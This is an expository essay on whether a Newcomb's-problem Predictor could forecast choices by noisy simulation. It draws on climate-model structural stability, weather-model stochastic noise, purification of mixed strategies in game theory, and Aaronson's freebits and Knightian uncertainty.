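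Frigg and colleagues also argue that the problem is widespread. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations makes only a small change to its behavior. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems cannot even be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues therefore say that forecasters should give some reason to think a nonlinear model is stable before using it to predict. They call the danger the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in the starting state leads to a very different outcome.

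Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated. They read the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond, and say the analogy fails for a great many of the models climate scientists use. A related defense is that climate scientists often want long-run averages rather than the state on a particular day. Frigg and colleagues grant that the two clouds of fish densities look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, but see no reason to expect this of other systems.

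Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, and give Hurricane Sandy as an example, but they doubt that this is common. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow at a measurable rate, but a lack of structural stability implies nothing about how large the errors will become, or how soon. They also think the error over one step is a poor measure of how close two models are.

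The pond example supports part of their case. Both rules give curves that rise from 0 to a peak of 1 and fall back to 0, and a continuous relabeling of the densities turns one rule into the other. The two rules are therefore equivalent in the sense that matters for structural stability, yet the Freshman still goes bankrupt. This fits Dethier's conclusion in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* that small errors in a model can mislead with or without anything resembling chaos.

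Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms, but their own claim is only that if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its structure limit how well it can forecast probabilities. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, notes that both sides agree model error is a real worry in some cases. Lam thinks it hopeless to demand a proof of stability for every model, and asks instead that the particular prediction be stable enough for its purpose.

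This weaker demand seems right, and a Predictor could try to meet it by slightly changing the simulation's rules and checking whether the choice changes. Predicting whether someone will take one box or two is also a much coarser task than predicting which of 32 slots a density will fall in, and Frigg and colleagues agree that coarse predictions are safer. A professor who has defended two-boxing for 20 years will probably take both boxes under any reasonable set of rules. Somebody who changes their mind every few minutes may be more like the pond. Nobody knows how many people are of each kind, since the dispute has been about climate models, not brains.

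The test can also be falsely reassuring, because all the variants may share a fault. Frigg and colleagues object to averaging over many models on similar grounds, since nobody can list all the possible models, it isn't clear how to assign probabilities to them, and the true one may not be among those listed. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018) reply that Frigg and colleagues underrate the tools statisticians have for model uncertainty, although they concede that there are serious limits in climate science. A Predictor with a long record of past Participants would be fairly well placed to use such tools, because it could give more weight to the models that had predicted best.

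### Adding noise to a biased simulation

The 100-step deliberation from the previous section shows how far random numbers can compensate for wrong rules. In that example, the total push toward one box averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so one-boxing was 84% likely.

Suppose the simulation has a fault that subtracts 0.15 at every step, perhaps because the simulated Participants worry too much about losing the sure $1,000. The simulated total then averages −5, and only 31% of runs end in one-boxing. A Predictor that relies on a single run is right 37% of the time. If it goes by the majority of three runs, it is right 31% of the time, and with very many runs, only 16%. Extra runs make the Predictor less accurate because they show more reliably what the wrong rules imply.

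A Predictor who suspects a fault but doesn't know its direction might add a random error to the rules, drawn once per run and centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per step, the share of runs that end in one-boxing rises from 31% to 41%. The new figure is less wrong, and somebody using it to take bets would lose less money. But most runs still end in two-boxing, so the Predictor still leaves the opaque box empty and is right only 16% of the time. Noise centered on zero can make a biased simulation less confident, but the Predictor can't learn from it which way the bias goes.

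A Predictor with an inaccurate model can use a record of past cases to correct its predictions. Suppose its simulation gave some earlier Participants a 31% chance of taking one box, but 84% of them did. The Predictor can then predict 84% whenever the simulation gives 31%, without knowing what is wrong with the model's rules. This works as long as the fault affects new Participants in the same way as earlier ones.

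### Random terms in weather models

Weather forecasters deliberately add random numbers to their models' rules. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes too big to show individual clouds, so it uses a formula, called a parameterization, to estimate the clouds' combined effect from the conditions in each box. Two boxes with the same average temperature and humidity can contain different clouds, so a formula that always gives the same answer for the same conditions leaves out some of the variation.

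One widely used remedy has the long name of stochastically perturbed parameterization tendencies, or SPPT. The "tendencies" are the changes in temperature, wind and so on that the formulas produce at each time step. SPPT multiplies them by 1 + r, where r is a random number that varies over the map and over time. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025), a study of extreme temperature and rainfall, uses a version with three settings:

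- a strength of 0.3, with r cut off at two standard deviations, so that the multiplier stays between about 0.4 and 1.6
- a length scale of 500 km, so that nearby places get similar multipliers
- a time scale of 6 hours, so that a multiplier fades gradually and is not redrawn at every step

If the formulas would warm a box by one degree, the perturbed model might warm it by 0.8 or 1.3 degrees, and would keep warming it too little or too much for some hours.

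The time scale matters because errors redrawn at every step mostly cancel out, as they did in the simulated deliberation. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) reports that, according to both theory and numerical experiments, random terms generally have to persist over time to produce realistic ensembles. SPPT lies between an error that stays constant for a whole run and one that is redrawn at every step. In the 100-step deliberation, noise that keeps nine-tenths of its value from one step to the next would give the total a standard deviation of about 4, compared with 10 for a constant error of the same size and 1 for noise redrawn at every step.

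There is fairly good evidence that random terms help. Ensembles without them tend to be too narrow, meaning that their forecasts differ less from each other than from the actual weather. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread* credits random terms with reducing this problem and making forecasts more reliable, particularly from the medium range up to a season ahead. *How different are deterministic physics suites when coupled to fixed model dynamics* (2026) credits SPPT with a good match between spread and error in the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It adds that researchers still know little about how random terms, as opposed to fixed formulas, affect atmospheric circulations at intermediate scales.

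The practice has carried over to forecasting systems that learn from data. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a learned model for regional forecasts that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. The starting noise roughly corresponds to uncertainty about the present weather, and the noise added at each later stage corresponds to SPPT.

The real clouds in a grid box have a definite arrangement, and a model with much smaller boxes would capture more of it. The noise represents both ignorance and model error, and modelers set its strength at least partly by testing. The settings in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, for example, came from comparing several values. Forecasters can use this kind of noise with confidence because they can check their forecasts against the actual weather the next day.

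### Checking the forecasts

The simplest check of calibration is to count how many of the days with a 70% forecast of rain were wet. With 100 such days, chance alone would typically shift the percentage of wet days by 4.6 points, and with 1,000 days by 1.4 points, so small calibration errors show up only in long records.

For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters also compare an ensemble's spread with its error. If the members typically differ from their average by two degrees, the average should typically miss the real temperature by about two degrees. If it misses by three, the ensemble is too narrow and the noise may need to be stronger. Forecasters also rank the members from coldest to warmest and see where the real temperature falls. Nine members leave ten places for it, including the two ends, and over many days it should land in each about equally often. If it lands outside the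 members' range on half of all days, instead of a fifth, the ensemble is badly overconfident.

A Predictor could do the first check with people by collecting the Participants to whom it gave a 70% probability of one-boxing. It couldn't do the check with only one person. Neal requires that Participants have no reason to care how the Predictor will forecast them in future, and thinks this probably means nobody can play more than once.

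A particular day's weather also happens only once, but forecasts for different days concern the same atmosphere under the same laws. A model that handles clouds badly on Tuesday will probably handle them badly in a similar way on Wednesday. Two Participants are different systems, though they share a basic biology, so some faults in a brain simulation would affect everybody alike and show up in the record. Other faults might make the simulation of one person too cautious and that of another too bold. These errors could cancel in the overall record, like the errors about cautious and impulsive people in the previous section.

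Checking each group separately would catch more of these faults, but luck matters more in smaller groups. Among 1,000 Participants given a probability of 80%, luck would typically move the share of one-boxers by 1.3 points. If the Predictor sorts them into 50 types of 20 people each, luck would typically move each type's share by 9 points, which would hide most faults.

Whether this matters depends on how accurate the Predictor needs to be. Neal defines R partly by how often past predictions were right, and allows it to vary within a small margin. A Participant who trusts that record doesn't need to know whether the simulation's rules are correct, or even whether there is a simulation. A few hundred past one-boxers and as many two-boxers would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 0.6 from the 0.5005 at which EDT starts to recommend one box. For the Participant to be 95% confident that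 the accuracy is at least 0.9999, the record would have to include about 30,000 one-boxers and 30,000 two-boxers, all predicted correctly.

The Predictor could check its simulation of a particular Participant by testing it on smaller things, such as what they do while waiting in the examination room. This would catch large errors. But a simulation that correctly predicts a Participant's first minute of thought could still be wrong about what they decide an hour later, just as the Freshman's probabilities looked good at four weeks and were useless at eight.

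## An opponent whose payoffs are hidden

A Predictor may also be unaware of a private reason that leads the Participant to choose one way. Game theorists have studied this possibility for decades, because their models often assign a probability to a player's choice even though the player doesn't seem to toss a coin. Their best-known explanation is that the player has a definite reason that the opponent can't see.

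The standard example is matching pennies. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes it with two children, Ann and Bob. Each puts a coin on the table at the same moment, heads or tails up. Ann wins Bob's coin if the two match, and Bob wins Ann's if they differ.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. No pair of definite choices in this game is an equilibrium, because the loser would have done better by switching. But there is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses each action with a set probability. If Ann and Bob each play heads with probability ½, neither can gain by changing strategy.

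This equilibrium is a puzzling description of how people play. Few players seem to randomize, and it is hard to see why they would pick exactly these odds. If Bob plays heads and tails with equal probability, Ann breaks even on average whatever she does, so she might as well play heads every time. Yet in equilibrium she must play heads exactly half the time, because if she played heads 60% of the time, Bob would always play tails.

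### A small private bonus

In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, the economist Harsanyi (1973) solved both puzzles by adding small private differences to the players' payoffs. Suppose Ann gets a bonus of *a* coins for playing heads, where *a* is equally likely to be anything between −e and e. A negative bonus is a penalty. Bob's bonus for heads, *b*, is drawn independently in the same way. Each player knows the range but sees only their own bonus.

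1. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play heads or tails.
2. Heads is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) + a = a coins to her on average, and tails is worth 0.
3. She therefore plays heads if *a* is positive and tails if it is negative.
4. Bob can't see *a*, but he knows it is positive half the time, so he faces a 50–50 opponent. By the same reasoning he plays heads exactly when *b* is positive, which makes Ann's assumption in step 1 correct.

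Each player's choice is as unpredictable to the other as a fair coin toss, even though neither player tosses a coin or is indifferent between heads and tails. If Ann's bonus is 0.03, for example, heads is better for her by 0.03 coins.

In this version, play is 50–50 whatever the size of e. As e shrinks toward zero, the game turns into ordinary matching pennies and the players' behavior already matches its mixed equilibrium. With lopsided bonuses, the odds do depend on e. Zollman's example uses bonuses between −e and 2e, so heads has an advantage. If Bob plays heads with probability p and Ann with probability q, Ann plays heads when *a* is above 2 − 4p, and Bob plays heads when *b* is above 4q − 2. Solving for both probabilities gives:

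| e (in coins) | Ann plays heads | Bob plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.1 | 51.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.01 | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Zollman's printed formula for these probabilities contains a slip, but the limit of one half is right. Tiny bonuses can decide a player's choice only if the opponent's choice is very close to 50–50, so the equilibrium must be close to 50–50 too.

Game theorists call this result purification, because it replaces a mixed strategy with definite ("pure") choices. Harsanyi proved it for the mixed equilibria of nearly all games with finitely many players and actions. As the private differences shrink, the mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in which almost every player has a single best action. The theorem has four main conditions:

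- The private differences are independent across players.
- They vary smoothly enough that exact ties have probability zero.
- Everybody knows how the differences are distributed, although each player sees only their own.
- The equilibrium is "regular", which roughly means that a small change to the equations defining it moves the solution only slightly.

Regularity often fails in games with several moves, and some of their mixed equilibria have no purified version. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends Harsanyi's approach to these games by adding random disturbances to the payoffs at every possible end of the game, but these disturbances are still independent across players.

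Purification can be impossible when the players' private information is correlated. In an example by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal, the players of matching pennies each see a private number between 0 and 1 that has no effect on the payoffs. Ann's number is never higher than Bob's, and all such pairs are equally likely. If Ann sees 0.9, she knows that Bob's number lies between 0.9 and 1. For her to consider heads and tails equally likely, Bob must play heads on half of that range. The same is true of the range from 0.8 to 1, in case she sees 0.8, and of the range above nearly every other number she could see. Bob would therefore have to play heads on half of every range, however short, and no rule that assigns a definite choice to each number can do that.

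### Probability as the other player's belief

Purification still needs a random draw to determine Ann's bonus. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) need no such draw. In their account, Ann makes a definite choice, and her "mixed strategy" is Bob's uncertainty about that choice, which they call his conjecture.

They prove that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture. Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1. Matching pennies shows why the theorem holds. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that Ann will play heads. A rational Bob then plays tails. Ann knows his payoffs, his rationality and his conjecture, so she is certain he will play tails, and she plays tails to match him. But Bob knows that she is certain of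 this and that she is rational, so he should be sure she will play tails, which contradicts his 70% estimate. Any number except 50% leads to a similar contradiction.

With three or more players, two of them might disagree about the third, so the theorem needs stronger assumptions. Any differences in the players' beliefs must come from differences in their information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

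Aumann and Brandenburger suggest a case in which Ann could plausibly know what Bob thinks she will do. A woman buying a car knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of this example, but it resembles how a Predictor might sort Participants into types and look up what each type has done before. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), however, find in *Epistemic Game Theory* that such theorems often require knowledge so strong that it is hard to see as a justification for equilibrium.

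In this account, the probability reflects ignorance. A full description of Ann's state includes her choice, so anyone with that description would know what she chooses. Aumann and Brandenburger argue that she is still free, because she can do whatever she likes, and her state would be different if she chose differently.

The account also barely constrains how often Ann plays heads. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that it predicts only that each player will choose a best response to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both best responses to a 50–50 opponent, so the account rules out neither. Every Ann in a population could play heads consistently with the account, as long as every Bob still put the chance of heads at 50%. Purification implies more, because the bonuses really are positive half the time, which makes Bob's 50% calibrated as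 well as reasonable.

### Players who do randomize

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists use "strategy" in ways that don't fit its usual meaning, which often leads to confusion. He thinks an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it a good one. In a mixed strategy, the probability may therefore belong to those considerations, such as what the opponent expects, and not to the plan. WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Pure strategy* summarizes his account of purification as the idea that a mixed strategy "merely reflects our lack of knowledge" of how the players decide and what they know. Neal gives almost the same reason for putting random numbers into a simulation.

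The older view is that players randomize on purpose, to keep an opponent from working out what they will do. People certainly do this sometimes, and Osborne and Rubinstein mention random bluffing in poker and random tax audits. But they think equilibrium theory misdescribes the motive. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate, because the rate affects how honest they are. It also cares whether it audits often or rarely, whereas players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between all the actions they might take.

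Zollman argues that the point of mixing in game theory is usually to make somebody else uncertain about one's action, not to be uncertain about it oneself, and that there may be other ways to do that. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell found one in 1949 for an idealized form of poker. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, two players each put $1 in the pot. The responder's card is face up and shows, say, 0.6. The bettor's card is hidden and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The bettor can bet $2 or not, the responder can match the bet or fold, and the higher card wins.

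The bettor should always bet with a card above 0.6 and bluff with a third of the lower ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so a responder who calls wins $3 a third of the time and loses $3 otherwise, for an average loss of $1. Folding also costs $1, so the responder can't exploit the bettor either way. The bettor could roll a die to decide when to bluff, but could equally well bluff whenever the card is below 0.2. The responder can't see the card and faces the same odds in both cases, because the shuffle already supplies all the randomness the bettor needs.

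This works because the card is hidden and everyone knows how the cards are distributed. Outside card games, the equivalent of the card is harder to identify. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a manager whose decisions depend on what he had for breakfast. They find it hard to believe that people's deliberate choices depend on things those people consider irrelevant. The resulting behavior would also be fragile, since a rise in the price of eggs could change what the manager eats and therefore how often he takes each action. And economists who use mixed equilibria rarely say what the hidden factors are.

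Deliberate randomization avoids these problems, but it doesn't solve the original puzzles of why an indifferent player would bother to randomize or would choose the equilibrium odds. The case for it is strongest against an opponent who is good at reading people. The poker player Annie Duke found that whenever she adapted to Erik Seidel, he adapted faster. She switched to a strategy that limited the most she could lose, and beat him. Her win doesn't settle whether players need a coin or other random device, because other poker writers recommend basing decisions on details the opponent won't think of, such as how long one has been at the table. Experiments can test how well people randomize when they try.

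### From an opponent to a Predictor

Purification supports part of Neal's proposal. A Predictor who doesn't know a Participant's motives can treat those motives like brain details that a scan missed, and draw them at random once per run.

But Harsanyi's theorem concerns small differences in payoffs, which matter in matching pennies only because the two options are otherwise equally good. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor accuracy of 0.9, EDT favors one box by $799,000 and CDT favors both boxes by $1,000, so a private taste worth a few cents would change neither recommendation. Neal also stipulates that Participants care only about the money, so people who choose differently must be following different decision rules, or applying the same rule more or less well. The hidden factor is then more like a belief about decision theory than a bonus for heads. A tiny influence might still tip somebody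 who finds the arguments evenly balanced, but most people who have made up their minds are not close to indifferent, as Ann is.

The theorem also assumes that everybody knows the distribution of the hidden factor. Suppose Bob and Ann both believe that all bonuses lie between −e and e, but Ann's is really drawn from the range −e to 2e. She expects Bob to play heads half the time, so she plays heads whenever her bonus is positive, which happens two-thirds of the time. Bob still expects her to play heads half the time. His error is the same whether e is a whole coin or a thousandth of one, so a Predictor can't safely guess how hidden motives are distributed just because they are weak.

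A Predictor could get the distribution from records of other people. This fits an interpretation of mixed strategies that Osborne and Rubinstein describe, in which each probability is the share of a large population that takes that action. If 60% of past Participants of some type took one box, a simulation that gives each simulated person the motives of a randomly chosen member of that type should reproduce the 60%. But the simulation may still predict an individual member poorly. Neal imagines a philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer. The Predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students and have no skill at predicting the few with a background like hers. She has only one set of motives, and records of other people don't show how motives like hers are distributed.

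Independence is a bigger obstacle. In Harsanyi's version of matching pennies, Bob's choice is independent of Ann's bonus. If a Predictor's forecast were likewise independent of the Participant's choice, it would be "one box" equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal requires the Predictor to be equally accurate about both groups, so its accuracy R would have to equal 1 − R, or one half. EDT recommends one box only when R is above 0.5005. A Predictor who fully met the theorem's independence condition would therefore do no better than chance, and there would be no Newcomb problem.

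A Predictor with any skill has to learn something about the Participant's hidden factors. In matching pennies, if Bob had a scanner that could tell with 80% accuracy whether Ann's bonus was positive, he could win 80% of the games if she simply followed her bonus. She would lose 0.6 coins per game on average, and would do better to toss a real coin that the scanner couldn't predict.

Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, model this danger. Each player has a private belief about how likely the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy, and a player who thinks this likely has a positive reason to randomize. Reny and Robson show that the regular equilibria of a typical two-person game can arise in this way, with almost every player strictly preferring the strategy they use. They therefore interpret a mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomization and partly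 the opponent's uncertainty about which randomization the player will use.

Their model is closer to a Predictor than Harsanyi's is, but a Participant in the standard Newcomb problem has little reason to hide. Bob gains when he predicts Ann correctly, whereas a one-boxer gets the million only if the Predictor predicts them correctly. So Neal thinks that Participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomize.

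Purification can describe the uncertainty that remains after the Predictor scans a Participant. Suppose the scan shows that the Participant leans toward taking one box but misses some of their motives, and people with the same scan result take one box 80% of the time. Among those people, the missed motives are independent of the forecast, because the forecast depends only on the scan. The Predictor can therefore draw the missed motives at random, as long as it draws them from the posterior given the scan rather than from the whole population's distribution.

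## A brain state that cannot be copied

Every simulation so far has drawn its random numbers from some distribution, such as the Predictor's posterior or a record of other people's choices. A Predictor with no distribution could not run one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks physics might put a Predictor in this position. His 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores the idea that some facts about a brain cannot be measured without damage and have no correct probability. Aaronson is skeptical of the idea but thinks it deserves a serious look. The idea starts from a theorem about copying.

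### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, such as the polarization of a single photon. Two numbers, a and b, describe its state, with a² + b² = 1. (They are complex numbers in general, but real ones are enough here.) A measurement gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b², and it leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result. The original a and b are then lost, so an observer gets only a single 0 or 1 from a state described by two exact numbers.

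The no-cloning theorem prevents an observer from avoiding this problem by making 10,000 copies of the qubit, measuring them all and estimating a² from the share of zeros. Suppose a machine copies 0 correctly, giving two qubits that both read 0, and copies 1 correctly too. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn a combination of 0 and 1 into the same combination of "both 0" and "both 1". If a² = b² = ½, the resulting qubits are linked and always agree when measured. Two real copies would agree only half the time, because each would independently read 0 half the time.

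The theorem rules out only perfect copies of unknown states. Anyone who knows a and b can prepare as many such qubits as they like. Machines can also make imperfect copies. The best of these machines turns one unknown qubit into two, each of which would pass a test for the original state five times out of six.

The wrong measurement can also change what the Participant does. Take one qubit with a = b = 0.71 and another with a = 0.71 and b = −0.71. Measuring whether each is 0 or 1 gives 0 half the time for both, but a different kind of measurement always gives "left" for the first and "right" for the second. Suppose a Participant will take one box if a qubit in the brain comes out "left". If the Predictor's scanner measures whether that qubit is 0 or 1, the result doesn't help predict the choice. The scan also leaves the qubit with only a half chance of coming out "left", so a Participant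 who was certain to take one box is now as likely to take both. Neal lets the Predictor examine people only in ways that don't alter their thinking beyond mundane effects such as boredom, so this scan would break the rules of the problem.

Neal points out that in a world of classical physics, a Predictor could in principle measure every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing anyone, and then calculate what would happen next. In a quantum world, perfect simulation is impossible even in principle. The uncertainty that remains is hard to classify as either ignorance or chance. If knowing the qubit's state would improve the forecast, the uncertainty counts as ignorance under the definition used here, but even a better scanner couldn't remove it.

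### Knowing the odds is enough

Aaronson once seemed to give quantum mechanics much less importance. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, an early blog post on Newcomb's problem, he argued for taking one box. An anonymous reader objected that nature is fundamentally random, so even an exact copy of Aaronson would make different choices. Aaronson replied that the same problem would arise if the Predictor knew the quantum state of the Participant's brain. The Predictor needs only the probabilities of the possible choices, because it can fill the box with a matching probability. But Aaronson added, with a smiley, that one might argue the Predictor couldn't learn that state without violating the no-cloning theorem.

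The later essay develops that afterthought, and the two positions are compatible. A quantum state, together with the laws of physics, gives definite probabilities for what will happen next. If the Predictor knows the state, it can represent the remaining uncertainty correctly with random numbers, but otherwise it doesn't know which probabilities to use.

For example, suppose that a photon will reach the Participant's brain during deliberation, and that "left" leads to one-boxing.

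| Where the photon comes from | What the Predictor knows | What the simulation can do |
|---|---|---|
| A laser set to make "left" certain | The state | Show one-boxing every time |
| A laser set to make "left" 50% likely | The state | Draw "left" in half of all runs |
| A laser whose setting depends on a die roll | The odds of each state | Draw a setting, then draw a result |
| A source that left no usable record | Neither the state nor the odds | Draw only from odds that the Predictor assumes |

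The 50% laser is the simplest case of real chance, and a stochastic simulation reproduces it perfectly. The die roll adds ignorance about the setting. The Predictor can treat that ignorance like a blurred scan and sample from the known odds. Aaronson's essay is about the photon in the last row.

### Uncertainty without a number

Economists call uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability "Knightian," after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable "risk" in the 1920s. Aaronson gives the example of someone who thinks a homeowner will default on a mortgage with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 but won't narrow it down further. Such a person's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions. Another name for this is ambiguity, and *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large literature on how to make decisions with beliefs of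 this kind.

Aaronson uses the idea to ask whether people are unpredictable in a stronger sense than a radioactive atom is. Nobody can say when the atom will decay, but physicists know the probability that it will decay in any given period, and no one thinks its unpredictability makes it free. A person would be unpredictable in the stronger sense if nobody could know even the probabilities of their choices. Aaronson calls this "Knightian freedom" and considers it necessary but not sufficient for free will.

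Knightian freedom requires that nobody could have found the right probabilities from evidence available beforehand without damaging the person. Being hard to predict in practice is not enough. The Freshman Apprentice had wrong probabilities for his fish pond, but the Senior Apprentice had better ones, and he could have learned her rule.

### Freebits

The laws of quantum mechanics don't seem to leave room for this kind of uncertainty, since they give exact probabilities for any given state. Aaronson looks for it instead in the universe's initial state. The philosopher Carl Hoefer and the physicist Cristi Stoica had proposed something similar, and Aaronson also finds the idea in Alan Turing's work.

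Aaronson defines a freebit as a qubit for which even the most complete description available to anyone involves Knightian uncertainty. To say which qubits might qualify, he defines a past macroscopic determinant as a set of large-scale facts about the past from which someone with unlimited computing power could work out the qubit's state, using the laws of physics. A photon from a laser has such a determinant, because the laser's settings fix the photon's state, and someone could have written them down without touching the photon.

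Photons in the cosmic background radiation are better candidates for freebits. They have been traveling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and their earlier history goes back through a hot plasma toward the beginning of the universe. No instrument recorded the state of any particular photon, and perhaps no large-scale fact ever determined it. Anyone who measures one now can learn something about its state only by disturbing it.

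A freebit matters to a prediction only if something amplifies its effects. Aaronson suggests this could happen at the ion channels in nerve cells, which are tiny gates in the cell membrane. Whether a nerve cell fires depends on how many of these channels open. When a cell is close to its threshold, a single channel might determine whether it fires, and that might change the activity of many other cells and eventually a decision. The brain would only have to be sensitive enough to small disturbances for this to happen, and would not have to be a quantum computer.

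The required sensitivity is a serious difficulty. A typical background photon carries only about a fortieth of the thermal energy that molecules have at body temperature. It could hardly force a channel open, so at most it might tip one that was about to open anyway. Amplification is still possible, since a chaotic system can magnify any disturbance, but the photon would be acting amid a lot of ordinary thermal noise.

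The speed of amplification matters a lot for Newcomb's problem. If a photon takes a week to affect a decision, the photons that affect today's choice arrived last week. By the time of the examination, their effects may have grown large enough for a scanner to detect without harming anyone. Photons that arrive after the examination would matter only if their effects grew within the hour or so the Participant spends deliberating. Neal's sealed rooms would also keep out new background photons, so the main concern would be any freebits already in the Participant's brain or in the rooms.

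### What would refute the picture

Aaronson's proposal depends on facts about physics and the brain, so evidence could refute it. The most direct refutation would be a machine that scanned people without harming them and then gave accurate probabilities for their choices, even if it could not foresee every choice. If it gave many choices a probability of 70%, people made about 70% of them, and no other information that anyone could have collected would have improved those probabilities, there would be little reason to explain the choices by Knightian uncertainty.

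Neuroscientists could also refute it without building such a machine. They might find that brains damp out microscopic disturbances or amplify them too slowly to affect decisions. Or they might trace all the noise that matters to sources with past macroscopic determinants. Cosmologists could undermine it by finding a law that fixed the exact initial state of the universe.

Nobody has made any of these discoveries, but what we know about other systems gives some reason for doubt. Aaronson considers the objection that the weather is also chaotic and should amplify freebits as well as a brain does. Yet weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities. Physicists also assign probabilities to the unknown microscopic states of a gas, and they predict its pressure and temperature very accurately. If states left over from the early universe affect clouds and gases, they seem to act like ordinary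 noise there. A defender of freebits could answer that a gas averages over vast numbers of particles, whereas a decision might depend on very few. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence that unknown quantum states affect brains in a way that ordinary probabilities could not describe.

### Can a Predictor decline to give a probability?

Many Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities, say that Knightian uncertainty is only a name for the limits of human reasoning. People sometimes fail to think of the hypothesis that turns out to be true, and they can't turn a vague feeling into an exact number. But neither problem requires a special kind of uncertainty. A person can reserve some probability for possibilities they haven't thought of, and expect their estimate to change a great deal as they learn more. They still need a best guess when they have to act. Someone asked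 to name the exact minute when a particular dinosaur hatched would find the question ridiculous, but if their life depended on the answer, they would choose a minute near the middle of the range they consider plausible.

A contributor to the discussion of *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* also complains that the term suggests an uncertainty nobody can reduce, when there are several ways to reduce it or divide it up. This is a fair criticism of most uses of the term, but freebits, if they exist, would be an exception, because a Predictor couldn't learn their states without disturbing them.

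Bayesians also have a formal argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and a bookmaker can sell one to anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability. Aaronson replies that such arguments usually assume a rational person will take one side or the other of any bet. Without that assumption, a person can hold a range of probabilities and still avoid a guaranteed loss. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads. Someone who puts the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 might buy the ticket for 40 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

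Refusing can be costly, though. Suppose this person is offered a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another with the same terms for tails. One well-known rule for Knightian uncertainty is to judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. For either bet, that result is 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50, a loss of 6 cents. The person would therefore turn down each bet if offered it alone, even though taking both guarantees a profit of 10 cents.

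The rule also makes people avoid free information. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two bets the person gets. Before that toss, their expected profit is 5 cents whatever the bias of the other coin, so they accept. If they see the result before deciding, they refuse whichever bet they get. They would therefore pay a few cents not to see it. They could avoid this by sticking to a plan made in advance, but in this example they would then act just like a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of one half.

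*Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the main practical argument for using ranges of probabilities in decisions, which is that avoiding ambiguity is sometimes desirable. Even if it succeeds, there could be other reasons to hold imprecise beliefs. For example, a range might be the most accurate description of weak evidence, even if it doesn't help anybody bet.

Aaronson's better argument is about where a Bayesian's probabilities come from. Bayesians use Bayes's rule to revise a prior, the probabilities they start with, but the rule doesn't determine which prior to choose. Two Bayesians with different priors might give the same Participant a 30% and a 90% chance of taking one box without either making a mistake in reasoning. If no evidence could settle their disagreement before the choice, it looks very much like Knightian uncertainty, even though each has an exact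 number. Some economists assume that rational people have a common prior, which would remove the disagreement, but it is hard to see why rational people would have to.

In an appendix, Aaronson discusses the universal prior as one candidate for a shared prior. It assigns more probability to patterns that a short computer program can produce. However, no computer can calculate it exactly, and the probabilities it gives depend partly on the choice of programming language, so it would be little use to a Predictor who needs a number before the Participant enters the room.

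### What this means for filling the box

The Bayesians are right that a Predictor who must either fill the box or leave it empty has to act as if one choice were more likely, or else choose at random. But this doesn't show that the resulting forecasts will be accurate.

Suppose the probability that a Participant takes one box is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on a freebit. If the Predictor fills the box, it might be right only 30% of the time. If it leaves the box empty, it might be right only 10% of the time. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 50% accuracy, and no other method guarantees more. A Bayesian Predictor who treats every value in the range as equally likely would average them to 0.6, so it would fill the box and expect to be right 60% of the time. The extra 10 points come entirely from its assumption about the freebit.

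If the probability of one-boxing ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 instead, the Predictor could fill the box and be right at least 60% of the time without assuming anything about the freebit. So Knightian uncertainty prevents a useful forecast only when the range includes one half. A firm one-boxer whose brain contains thousands of freebits might still be easy to predict.

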